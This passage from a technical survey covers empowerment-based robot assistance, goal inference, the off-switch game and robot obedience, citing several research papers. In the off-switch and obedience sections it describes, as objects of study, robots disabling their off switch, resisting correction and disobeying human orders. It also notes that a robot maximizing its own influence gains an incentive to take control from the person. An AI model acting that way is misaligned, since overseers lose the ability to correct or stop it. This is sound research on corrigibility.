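The inequality holds for every way of choosing presses, including the one that maximizes influence on the trolley, so the person's empowerment over the trolley is at most the capacity of the channel from their press to the robot's action. The same argument, applied to the link between the robot's action and the trolley, shows that it is also at most the robot's own empowerment over the trolley. A person with two buttons gets at most 1 bit per press, however capable the robot is, and gets none if the robot cannot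 move the trolley.

Losses at the two stages accumulate. If the robot misreads 10 percent of presses and the trolley rolls the wrong way 10 percent of the time, each stage alone has a capacity of 0.53 bits. Together they send the trolley to the wrong end 18 percent of the time (in another 1 percent of cases, both errors occur and cancel out), and the capacity falls to 0.32 bits.

A person can also influence the robot without achieving anything useful. If the robot flashes a green light for "left" and a red light for "right" but leaves the trolley where it is, the person has 1 bit of influence over the robot and none over the trolley.

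The limit does not apply when the person can also act directly. Someone who pushes the trolley by hand while the robot ignores them has no influence on the robot and 1 bit of influence on the trolley. If the robot undoes every push, they have 1 bit of influence on the robot and none on the trolley. We can therefore infer how much a person can achieve from the robot's responsiveness only if we also know how else their action affects the outcome.

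### Coupled empowerment maximization

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used the idea to control a companion in a video game. An NPC, or non-player character, is a character that the computer controls. Designers usually script companions in advance, and the scripts fail when the game produces a situation that nobody planned for. The paper's companion has no script and no model of the player's goals. At each turn it chooses the action a with the highest value of

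0.5 · E[Emp(player)] + 0.3 · E[Emp(companion → player)] + 0.2 · E[Emp(companion)]

The first term is the player's empowerment and the last is the companion's own. The paper calls the middle term transfer empowerment. It is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player perceives, and it gives the companion a reason to stay where it can affect the player. The symbol E stands for an average over what might happen after action a, including the player's possible moves.

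The companion compares the states its next action could lead to. It does not search for the response policy that would give the player the most influence, so it helps mainly by changing the player's situation.

The tests used a simple dungeon game where characters can move, shoot or do nothing, and the companion looks two of its own turns ahead. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy if the player's empowerment had any positive weight, because a dead player has no empowerment. The companion's own empowerment would have kept it out of a narrow corridor, where it has few places to go, but it followed the player through when the middle term had a weight of at least 0.3.

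The companion initially protected the player only if it looked far enough ahead to predict the player's death, because in most games an injured character acts as well as a healthy one until its health runs out. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore had the companion assume that a character's actions fail more often as its health declines. The companion also avoided the player's line of fire because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. To fix this, the researchers removed from its predictions any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero, and called this "trust".

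The second fix shows how much the result depends on the robot's model of the person. The player and the dungeon stayed the same, but the companion stopped fleeing once its model predicted different behavior from the player.

In these tests, the formula produced recognizably helpful behavior in a few small scenes. The authors chose the weights by trial and error, added the fixes after seeing failures in the same scenes, and judged the results by watching. No human players took part, so the tests do not show whether people would find the companion helpful. The companion also needs an accurate model of the game and of everything the player can do and see.

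The same calculation can be used to create opponents for the player. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) added a policy that minimizes empowerment and explored the resulting behavior in another qualitative study.

### Human-to-robot empowerment

Salge and Polani define human-to-robot transfer empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. They propose it as a rough substitute for the second of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which requires robots to obey people. Human empowerment replaces the law against harming people, and the robot's own empowerment replaces the law that robots must protect themselves. Salge and Polani present the three measures as guidelines to accompany a robot's main task and do not claim they are a complete ethics for robots.

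A human's action can affect what the robot senses in two ways. It can change something in the world that the robot perceives, or the robot can perceive the action and respond, which changes the robot's own situation. A designer can improve the second path, which is one reason Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction. In the robot-to-human direction, the corresponding path depends on the human's reactions, which the robot cannot redesign and which people should not have to adjust for its benefit.

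In one simulation, a safety mechanism shuts the robot down whenever the person comes too close. Human-to-robot empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot by stepping toward it. In a second simulation, the robot moves in the same direction as the person whenever it can see them. Human-to-robot empowerment is high wherever the robot has a clear view of the person and is outside the shutdown distance, even if the robot is far away.

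Salge and Polani note that the robot's movements can differ from the person's. As long as the robot responds consistently, as the contrary trolley driver does, the person can learn to use their own movements as commands. They also describe such a robot as amplifying the person's actions. A robot that doubles the distance of every trolley push adds no bits of empowerment, however, because amplification raises empowerment only if it creates more outcomes that the person can tell apart and choose between.

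The robot can lose influence when the person gains it. In the shutdown simulation, the robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring where the person gains influence over the robot's position. If one of them fully controls a shared variable, the other has no control over it. A robot that maximizes its influence over the person therefore has an incentive to take control away from the person. Salge and Polani give this as another reason to measure influence from the human to the robot.

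Salge and Polani point out that human-to-robot empowerment would equal human empowerment if the person and the robot could both sense everything. In an assistance game both players see the full state, so the two measures are equal unless a designer counts only part of the state. For the trolley, a designer could count the person's own position toward human empowerment and the trolley's position toward human-to-robot empowerment. Pressing the buttons would then add only to human-to-robot empowerment.

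The evidence consists of small simulations that map empowerment for different robot positions. In the second simulation, the robot was programmed to copy the person, so the map shows that responsiveness raises empowerment, but not that a robot would learn to be responsive by maximizing it. The calculations are also open-loop. Salge and Polani say that the action sequences should be able to react to the other agent, and that this would require a closed-loop version.

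They conjecture that human empowerment might be enough as the robot's only measure if the horizon were long enough. The robot would then have reason to stay in working order and respond to people, because a broken or unresponsive robot leaves people with fewer options later. They did not test this, and the required horizon is far longer than the few steps in their simulations.

### One side's influence is the other side's responsiveness

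The measures so far describe influence from the person's side. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures it from the receiving side, defining an agent's plasticity as the directed information from what the agent observes to what it does. A thermostat that switches on in the cold has some plasticity, while a machine that repeats a fixed routine has none.

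In their model, an agent and its environment take turns sending each other signals. Each chooses its next signal based on the history so far, so the two are mathematically interchangeable. Swapping "agent" and "environment" in the formula for one side's empowerment gives the formula for the other side's plasticity. The agent's empowerment therefore equals the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment.

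Abel and colleagues illustrate the result with two poker players, Alice and Bob, each of whom is the other's environment. If Alice has more chips, she can place a wider range of bets, so she has more ways to influence Bob. Bob's plasticity can then be higher too, even though his strategy hasn't changed.

The person with the buttons and the robot that drives the trolley are another such pair. If the robot follows each press and the person uses both buttons equally often, the robot's plasticity toward the presses is 1 bit per press. If the robot ignores the presses, its plasticity is zero, and so is the person's influence on it. The person can't change this by choosing different presses, because an agent has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions.

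For a particular person and robot, these quantities measure the influence that actually occurs, as effective empowerment does. If the person only ever presses "left", the robot's plasticity is zero even if the robot would have followed "right". To measure what the robot could respond to, Abel and colleagues take the maximum over a set of possible environments, which here would be the different ways the person might press.

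These quantities also depend on what counts as the environment. If the environment is the robot alone, the robot that undoes every push is highly plastic, and the person has one bit of influence over it. If the environment is the robot and the trolley together, and the person observes only where the trolley ends up, it has no plasticity. The equality holds in both cases, but only the second is about what the person can achieve.

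The paper also proves a limit on the combined influence in both directions. Suppose the person and the robot each choose between two signals for ten rounds. The mutual information between their signals is then at most 10 bits. By a version of Massey's conservation law, this mutual information equals the person's influence on the robot plus the robot's influence on the person. If the person chooses signals at random and the robot follows every one, all 10 bits run from the person to the robot, and the person learns nothing new from the robot's signals.

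A robot that warns or advises a person through its movements must therefore make some movements that the person's presses do not determine. The limit applies to influence in both directions during the same period, so the robot and the person can take turns, with the robot first showing the person something and then following their commands.

All of these results are theorems, and the paper reports no experiments. Abel and colleagues leave it to later work to find efficient ways to estimate plasticity and empowerment from data.

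## When goal inference gives the human influence and when it takes it away

A robot that works toward the human's own goal would seem to give the human influence over what happens. The argument has four premises:

1. Different goals call for different robot actions.
2. The human acts differently depending on the goal.
3. The robot can infer the goal from the human's action.
4. The robot acts on what it has inferred.

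If all four hold, a human with a different goal would have acted differently, and the robot would have helped bring about a different outcome. Suppose there are N goals, each requiring a different final state, and the robot always helps the human reach the right one. Then each of those states must follow from a different human action, so the human's empowerment is at least log₂ N bits.

Each premise can fail. In the cooking task, meat is a good first ingredient for the robot whichever recipe the human wants, so the first premise is false at that step. If the human also starts with meat, the second is false. Whether the third holds depends on the robot's model of how people choose. The fourth can fail even if the robot learns something, because its belief may not shift enough to change its action.

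The argument also assumes that the robot learns the goal from the human action whose influence we are measuring. A robot that already knows the goal may bring about the right outcome whatever the human does next.

### The block-building game

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test the third and fourth premises with a small building game. A human and a robot take turns placing four blocks, starting with the human. The human wants one of two Tetris shapes, and the robot doesn't know which. The human doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so every first placement is effectively the same action and reveals nothing about which shape the human wants. The robot then puts the second block on top of the first, which works for both shapes.

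Two blocks remain, one for each player, and each can go on top or at the side. The first shape, an L, needs one block on top and one at the side, while the second, the wide shape, needs both at the side. The pair gains a point for each correct placement and loses a point for each wrong one.

| Human's block | Robot's block | Finished shape | Reward if the human wants the wide shape | Reward if the human wants the L |
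|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | Wide shape | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | L | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | L | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | Tower | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the probability that the robot gives to the wide shape before the human places this block.

### The literal robot's ceiling

A literal robot reads the human's actions as if the human were working alone. Someone building the wide shape alone has to place the next block at the side. Someone building the L alone could place either block first, so the literal robot expects them to choose the side half of the time. If the human places the block on top, the robot becomes certain of the L. If the human places it at the side, Bayes' rule gives the wide shape a new probability of

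b⁺ = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this value an inference ceiling. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational human, so assuming that people choose more carefully cannot raise the ceiling. The robot will add its own block at the side only if it assigns a higher probability to the wide shape than to the L. This requires 2b / (1 + b) to exceed one half, so b must be above 1/3.

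Suppose b is 0.2 and the human wants the wide shape. If they place their block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 1/3. The robot still assigns the L twice the probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the L. If the human places their block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the L, so the human cannot produce the wide shape in this step.

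If there are two possible goals, and the human's action is one of k actions tied for best for the true goal and one of m for the other when a person works alone, seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of the true goal by m/k. In the block game, k is 1 and m is 2, so a block at the side doubles the odds of the wide shape, from 1:4 to 1:2. If both goals have the same best actions, the odds don't change.

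### The pragmatic robot

A pragmatic robot interprets the human's actions as chosen partly to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build one by starting with a human who works alone and a literal robot that expects such a human. They then add a pedagogic human, who teaches through their actions. This human anticipates how the literal robot will respond and chooses the action with the best result. The pragmatic robot expects the pedagogic human.

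The construction works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. When b is 0.2, a literal robot that always took its best action would build the L either way, so the pedagogic human would have no reason to prefer one placement. The paper therefore makes better robot actions more likely but not certain. With its rationality parameter for the robot set to 1, the literal robot answers a side block with another side block 34 percent of the time, and answers a top block with another top block 12 percent of the time. The human's expected rewards are then:

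| The human wants | Reward for placing at the side | Reward for placing on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

So the pedagogic human chooses the side for the wide shape and the top for the L. Someone building the L alone could use either, but if they avoid the side, a block there shows that the goal is the wide shape. A pragmatic robot that assumes a perfectly rational human can therefore infer the goal with certainty from one block, for any b other than 0 or 1.

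If the robot assumes the human is less rational, the human's action is weaker evidence of their goal. In this model, the odds of choosing the better of two actions are e^(β × difference in reward), where β measures the human's rationality. With b at 0.2 and β at 2, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape rises to only 42 percent after a side block, so it still builds the L. With β at 5, its belief rises to 71 percent.

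A strong initial belief in the L makes this much harder. If b is 0.01, the pedagogic human who wants the L prefers the top by only 0.017 points, and β would have to be about 270 for a side block to convince the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that if b is below 1/3, the rationality required grows exponentially as the imagined literal robot becomes more reliable. Their method avoids the problem by assuming perfect rationality. The robot then treats a side block as proof of the wide shape, even when, by the method's own reasoning, a real person who wants the L has almost no reason to avoid the side.

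### The human's channel to the finished shape

To find the human's channel, we hold each robot's response policy fixed and ask which shape follows each placement.

| Robot | Shape after a side block | Shape after a top block | Influence on the robot's block | Influence on the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, b below 1/3 | L | L | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Literal, b above 1/3 | Wide shape | L | 0 bits | 1 bit |
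| Pragmatic, any b between 0 and 1 | Wide shape | L | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the pragmatic strategy "maximally empowering" but do not calculate these numbers, which follow from their reward tables and the definition of channel capacity. Their claim is correct for this step of the game, because a person with two actions cannot have more than 1 bit of influence.

The paper does not discuss it, but the table also shows that when b is below 1/3, the literal robot responds to every human placement by cancelling the human's choice, much like the robot that undoes every push of the trolley. The pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whatever the human does, so the human decides the shape. A robot with no model of the human could do the same. In this game, better inference helps by stopping the robot from working against the human. A person who controls a trolley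 through buttons also needs the robot to respond, because otherwise nothing they want will happen.

Both results depend on what the model includes. The pragmatic robot's model has only two goals, so someone who wants a tower and places a block on top will get an L. The paper also leaves out unusual actions, such as putting a block far away from the others, because they are very unlikely under either goal. According to the paper, a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. A real person might stop the literal robot this way, so their influence might not be zero.

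### When one step is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this approach is optimal for a class of games that they call "action-separable". A game belongs to this class, from a given state and initial belief, if it meets these conditions:

- Every goal has at least one action that the pedagogic human would choose for it.
- No such action serves two goals.
- Signaling costs nothing. After the signal, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

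The paper calls the last condition zero-cost pedagogy. The block game meets it because each signal is also a correct placement. In the office-supplies game, the human sometimes has to accept a small loss to be understood, so the condition isn't met.

Theorem 1 states that in an action-separable game, the pedagogic human's policy and the pragmatic robot's policy are jointly optimal for the whole game in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. The human's first signal identifies the goal, and the robot then acts as if it had known the goal from the start. Because the signal does not reduce the reward, the pair earns the full-information reward, which no pair of policies can exceed. The players share this reward, so neither can do better by changing policy alone.

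The theorem is about reward, but under the stated conditions it also implies the argument's conclusion about influence. If each of the N goals requires a different final state, the human can reach any of these states from the same starting point by choosing a different action for each, so their empowerment over the final state is at least log₂ N bits.

These conditions are hard to meet. Each goal needs its own action, so a game with more goals than human actions can never be action-separable. With ten recipes and four possible moves in the kitchen, for example, at least two recipes must share a move.

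The paper's algorithm checks the conditions by calculating how a noisy literal robot would respond to each human action, then finding the best human actions for each goal. If an action serves two goals or reduces reward, the algorithm marks the game as not action-separable and returns no plan. Otherwise, it returns a list matching actions to goals. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times human actions times robot actions, which makes it about as fast as planning with a known goal.

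Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave two kinds of game for later work, those where an action only narrows down the goals and those that take several steps to resolve. Their evidence is proofs and calculations for the block game, with no human participants.

### Signals in longer tasks

Earlier studies applied the same reasoning to tasks with several steps. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a human who usually, but not always, picks the best action given how the robot will respond later. The robot uses the same model to interpret the human's actions, so the human's choices and the robot's interpretations depend on each other. The method works backward from the end of the task to find choices and interpretations that are consistent with each other at every step.

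In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The human does nothing on their second turn. A literal robot fails to infer the recipe from this, but a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. Doing nothing can therefore influence the robot if it expects the human to be teaching it.

With four recipes, Fisac and colleagues found that pragmatic robots and pedagogic humans made the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for literal robots and humans who acted as if alone. When the simulated humans chose much more randomly, those rates fell to 29 and 24 percent. Both comparisons change the human and the robot together, so we can't tell which change raised the success rate.

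Malik and colleagues varied the two separately, again in simulation with four recipes. If both the actual human and the one in the robot's model were fully rational, the success rates were:

| | Pedagogic human | Human who acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 74% |
| Literal robot | 100% | 70% |

The human's teaching made most of the difference here. A literal robot did as well as a pragmatic one when the human taught it, although its success rate fell to 75 percent if it expected the human to make mistakes. A pragmatic robot gained little when the human did not teach.

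Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether people do teach. Twelve participants cooked with each kind of robot on a screen. The pragmatic robot was marginally more successful overall, and clearly better only with five recipes, the largest number tested. Ten participants preferred it. The researchers had told everyone which robot expected to be taught, which may have affected these ratings, but many participants said they behaved much the same with both. One described choosing ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

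Even people who want to teach may use a different code than the robot expects. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person has a blue and a red button and wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. As with the trolley buttons, the person can press the button that matches the object's color or the opposite one, but either rule works only if the robot uses it too. Otherwise, the person gets the wrong object every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac choose one code by starting from what a person would do alone. They suggest, but do not test, that people would find this starting point natural.

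### The objection that pragmatic robots need a better human model

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: interpreting a pedagogic human literally, or interpreting a literal human as pedagogic. (A literal human pursues the goal without trying to teach.) They prove that the second mistake is always at least as bad, in any game where the players share a reward. From best to worst, the pairs rank as follows, with ties possible:

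1. A pragmatic robot with a pedagogic human
2. A literal robot with a pedagogic human
3. A literal robot with a literal human
4. A pragmatic robot with a literal human

The proof ranks the four pairs using three comparisons. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human by definition does no worse than a literal human. Finally, a literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

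We can see the ranking in the block game. Suppose people want the wide shape 20 percent of the time and the robot knows this, so b is 0.2.

| | Right shape with a pedagogic human | Right shape with a literal human | Human's influence on the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% | 1 bit |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |

The literal robot always builds the L, which is right 80 percent of the time. When a literal human wants the L but happens to place a block at the side, the pragmatic robot fails because it infers that they want the wide shape. The literal robot is therefore right more often with literal humans, even though it gives them no influence.

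Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on data from 60 people, whom other researchers had recruited online. Each participant crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or subtracted 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also receive the learner's points. Each robot then had to guess the rules from the route.

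As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, although this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the model assumed, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one.

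Part of the explanation is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the results with real people, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

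A model that predicts people better does not necessarily help the robot infer their goals. Suppose only people with one goal give a certain signal. A model that badly misjudges how often they give it will predict behavior poorly, but the robot will still infer the right goal whenever it sees the signal. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. In their data, a mixed model that predicted the teachers much better did not make the pragmatic robot more accurate.

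Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not the human model is accurate, and is less prone to overconfidence than a literal robot. Their reply judges robots by what the human could bring about instead of how often the robot is right. By this standard, the pragmatic robot is better in the block game whenever b is below 1/3, because its response policy gives the human 1 bit whether or not they intend to teach.

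Even with this reply, the problem that Milli and Dragan identify remains. People can use the extra influence only if they know how the robot will interpret their actions, and a literal human who wants the L will sometimes get the wide shape by accident. Such people might learn the rule after a mistake or two and then succeed every time. Neither paper tests this, and the grid experiment could not, because participants never saw how the robot interpreted their routes.

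### A robot that is certain of the goal

Correct inference can also take influence away. Suppose the human wants the L and the robot is certain of it, so b is 0. Whether the human places a block at the side or on top, the robot places one in the other position. The pair earns the full 2 points either way, and the human has no influence over the shape.

These are the same responses that the literal robot gives when b is 0.2. The human's channel is therefore the same in both cases, and only the human's goal determines whether the result is ideal or a failure. A pragmatic robot that starts out certain preserves no more influence, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

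The robot's certainty about the goal removes the human's influence only if the robot can reach that goal whatever the human does. If the robot is certain that the goal is the wide shape, the human can still make that shape impossible by placing a block on top. The human keeps 1 bit of influence, but if they want the wide shape, it only adds the ability to spoil it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that neither being corrigible nor benefiting people implies the other. In that paper, a corrigible system is one that remains responsive to human intervention.

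In an assistance game, a robot that keeps learning may become nearly certain of the human's goal. It learns the goal from the human's early actions, and their later actions may then make little difference. This is not a loss in the model, because the goal stays fixed for the whole game. But if a real person changed their mind halfway through, the robot would already have stopped looking for evidence of a different goal.

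### What uncertainty contributes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let people decide. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off, which has a value of 0.

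Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 3 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 1.4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average. The robot therefore prefers to wait. Waiting also gives the human 1 bit of influence over whether the action happens, compared with none if the robot acts at once.

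If the robot is certain that the action is worth 3, waiting for a rational human is worth the same as acting immediately. But if the human makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 2.7, so the robot does better by acting immediately. The uncertain robot still prefers to wait for this human, because waiting is worth 2.06 to it. It would stop waiting only if the human erred more than about 29 percent of the time.

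For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty is a reason to wait only if the human's decisions depend on the action's value. The paper's example of a human who should not have this influence is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, since the car has the right goal, driving safely to preschool, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is meeting it.

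In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less able to choose a good action to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the robot can learn the action's value only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another way to learn it might disable its off switch, find out the value, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates Ryan Carey's objection that a robot with wrong initial assumptions about the human's values or rationality may resist correction even though it was built to defer.

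### Obedience declines as the robot learns

In the off-switch game, the human responds to one proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction in which the human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the human wants. The orders don't affect the world directly, so the human can influence it only through the robot.

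The paper proves that always obeying is optimal only if the human always gives the best order. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can get more reward by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the human makes, the larger this advantage can eventually become, but the robot takes longer to learn because the orders are weaker evidence of what the human wants.

As its estimate approaches the truth, the robot follows an order only when that order is the best action. Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot does what the human ordered, so someone who gives the best order 70 percent of the time ends up with a robot that is 70 percent obedient. But this robot would take the same action whatever the order, so the human's influence is zero, as with the matching ingredients in the kitchen.

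The simulations in the paper give the robot ten possible actions at each step. If each leads to a different outcome, a robot that always obeys gives the human log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of influence per order. The human's influence falls to zero once the robot has fully learned the goal, but their reward rises as it learns, as long as the robot's model of what people might want is correct.

If the robot's model of what the human values is wrong, the human can lose both influence and reward. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models lacked some of the features the human cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have and could earn less reward than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more and still outperformed the always-obedient robot in the long run. The paper therefore recommends including too many features in the model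 rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The method applies to a robot that acts on the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the goal that makes the human's orders most probable. With a correct model, this robot follows the human's first order whenever any possible goal would justify it, so it should almost never refuse a first order. The robot can therefore obey every order for a trial period and check whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it would often have refused, it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were. The check relies on a property of this estimate, and the researchers do not know of a similarly simple test for the robot that is optimal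 when its model is correct.

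## Rewarding a robot for the human's empowerment

A robot that infers goals can go wrong in the set of goals it considers or in its model of how people choose. Du and colleagues propose a method that uses neither, AvE ("assistance via empowerment"), which rewards the robot for increasing the human's empowerment. They reason that a person who can reach more states can more easily reach whichever one they want, so the robot can help without knowing which one that is. Later work that learns a person's influence from data builds on AvE and a simpler method from 2022 that counts another agent's options.

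### The AvE reward

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions and comes to favor those that lead to more reward. Its reward in each state is

R(sᴿ, sᴴ) = R_original(sᴿ, sᴴ) + c · Emp(sᴴ)

where sᴿ and sᴴ are the robot's and the human's parts of the state. R_original covers whatever the designers want regardless of the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. Emp(sᴴ) is the robot's estimate of the human's empowerment over a fixed number of steps, and the weight c, which is zero or more, sets how much it counts. The goal parameter θ does not appear, so the robot needs no belief about it.

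AvE also models only one player, the robot. It treats the human's moves as part of how the environment changes, as Fern and colleagues did, so it cannot represent a person who teaches the robot or adapts to it. Because the added term depends on the state the person is in, the robot earns it mainly by changing that state, for example by opening a gate beside the trolley, rather than by responding to button presses.

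In the example with four doors, the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals may wrongly conclude that they want door B and open only B. The AvE robot opens both B and C. If the person can also stay where they are, opening B alone gives them two possible places to be, or 1 bit of empowerment, while opening B and C gives them three, or 1.58 bits. These numbers are the same whichever door the person wants, so the AvE robot cannot make a mistake by misreading the person's goal.

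The robot succeeds here because it can open both doors. If it could open only one, B and C would have equal scores, and it would have to pick one at random. Evidence about the person's goal would help it choose, but AvE does not use any.

### Estimating empowerment from random actions

Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long for a robot that learns while a person is using it. Du and colleagues therefore use a rough substitute, or proxy, which they compute as follows:

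1. Start a simulation in the state to be scored.
2. Take random actions for T steps and record the final state.
3. Repeat this N times from the same starting state.
4. Return the variance of the recorded final states.

On a grid, the robot can count the distinct final states and take the logarithm. In a deterministic world, this gives the person's empowerment if the simulations reach every possible final state. Counting doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost every simulation ends somewhere slightly different. The robot can instead use the variance of the final positions, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

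Du and colleagues compared the proxy with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum. Both are highest when the pendulum is upright and comparatively low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. The researchers left a rigorous study of the proxy to later work.

The proxy and empowerment can still disagree, because variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment depends on how many of them the person can choose between. Suppose one person can reach only the two ends of a ten-meter corridor, and another can stop at any of 11 points a meter apart. If random actions lead to each place equally often, the variance is 25 for the first person and 10 for the second. Their empowerment is 1 bit and 3.46 bits, so the proxy is higher for the person with less empowerment.

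A more serious problem is that variance includes noise, whereas empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's action. If a person presses the trolley buttons at random, the variance is the same whether the robot follows each press or picks an end at random, even though only the first robot gives the person any influence.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise that is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. Noise that is the same everywhere adds an equal amount to every state's variance, so it doesn't change which state scores highest, but uneven noise can. A reviewer of the paper gave the example of a wheelchair that can take its user across the street at a pedestrian crossing or in the middle of traffic. At the crossing, the user almost certainly reaches the other side. In traffic, the outcomes vary more, so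 the proxy rewards the wheelchair more for crossing there.

### The grid with heavy blocks

Du and colleagues first compared AvE with goal inference on a simulated grid. A simulated human heads straight for a goal, but blocks they cannot move are in the way. The robot can push a block into any adjacent free space. It sees the human and the blocks but not the goal.

The goal-inferring robot assigns a probability to each goal in a candidate set and updates the probabilities after every human move. In one version the set contains every space on the grid, and in another it contains only two goals, which may or may not include the true one. The AvE robot, which uses no candidate goals, simulates 1,000 random sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of human and blocks they produce.

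At the start, either two blocks trap the human in a corner or four blocks trap them in the center. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the human had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Robot | Human starts in the center | Human starts in a corner |
|---|---|---|
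| Goal inference, two goals, true one included | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Goal inference, two goals, true one missing | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Goal inference, every space a possible goal | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| AvE, counting final states | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |
| AvE, variance proxy | 100%, 6.71 steps | 99%, 8.79 steps |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |

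Goal inference worked better than AvE when the set of candidate goals was small and correct, because it succeeded every time and took fewer steps. With a large or incorrect set, it failed in about half of the trials that started in the center, while AvE never failed. Goal inference's low step count for the large set is misleading because it excludes the failed trials.

The failures happened when the robot was wrong or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The human then walked up to the block and waited. The robot learned nothing new from this, so it left the block in place, and neither of them did anything useful before time ran out. AvE avoids this because a block next to the human takes away a space they could have moved to. The robot gains reward by pushing the block away, even though it doesn't know the goal is underneath. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two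 methods, since a goal-inferring robot that got stuck this way could switch to empowerment and uncover the goal.

The failure also depends on how the goal-inferring robot interprets waiting. In the cooking task, Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot worked out the right recipe from the human doing nothing for a turn. A robot on the grid could likewise treat someone's stopping beside a block as evidence that they want what is under it. One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper complained that it does not explain exactly how its goal-inferring robot updates its probabilities. The 50 percent success rate is therefore better evidence about this particular robot than about goal inference in general.

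Another reviewer noted that in both of the paper's test environments, being able to reach more states directly improves the human's chance of reaching the goal. On an open grid, every space that the robot clears is either the goal or a possible way to it. But if the goal is at the end of a narrow tunnel, the human has to give up empowerment to get there, and a robot that gave enough weight to empowerment would prefer to keep the human outside. AvE also did much worse when *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested it on harder tasks.

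### The Lunar Lander study

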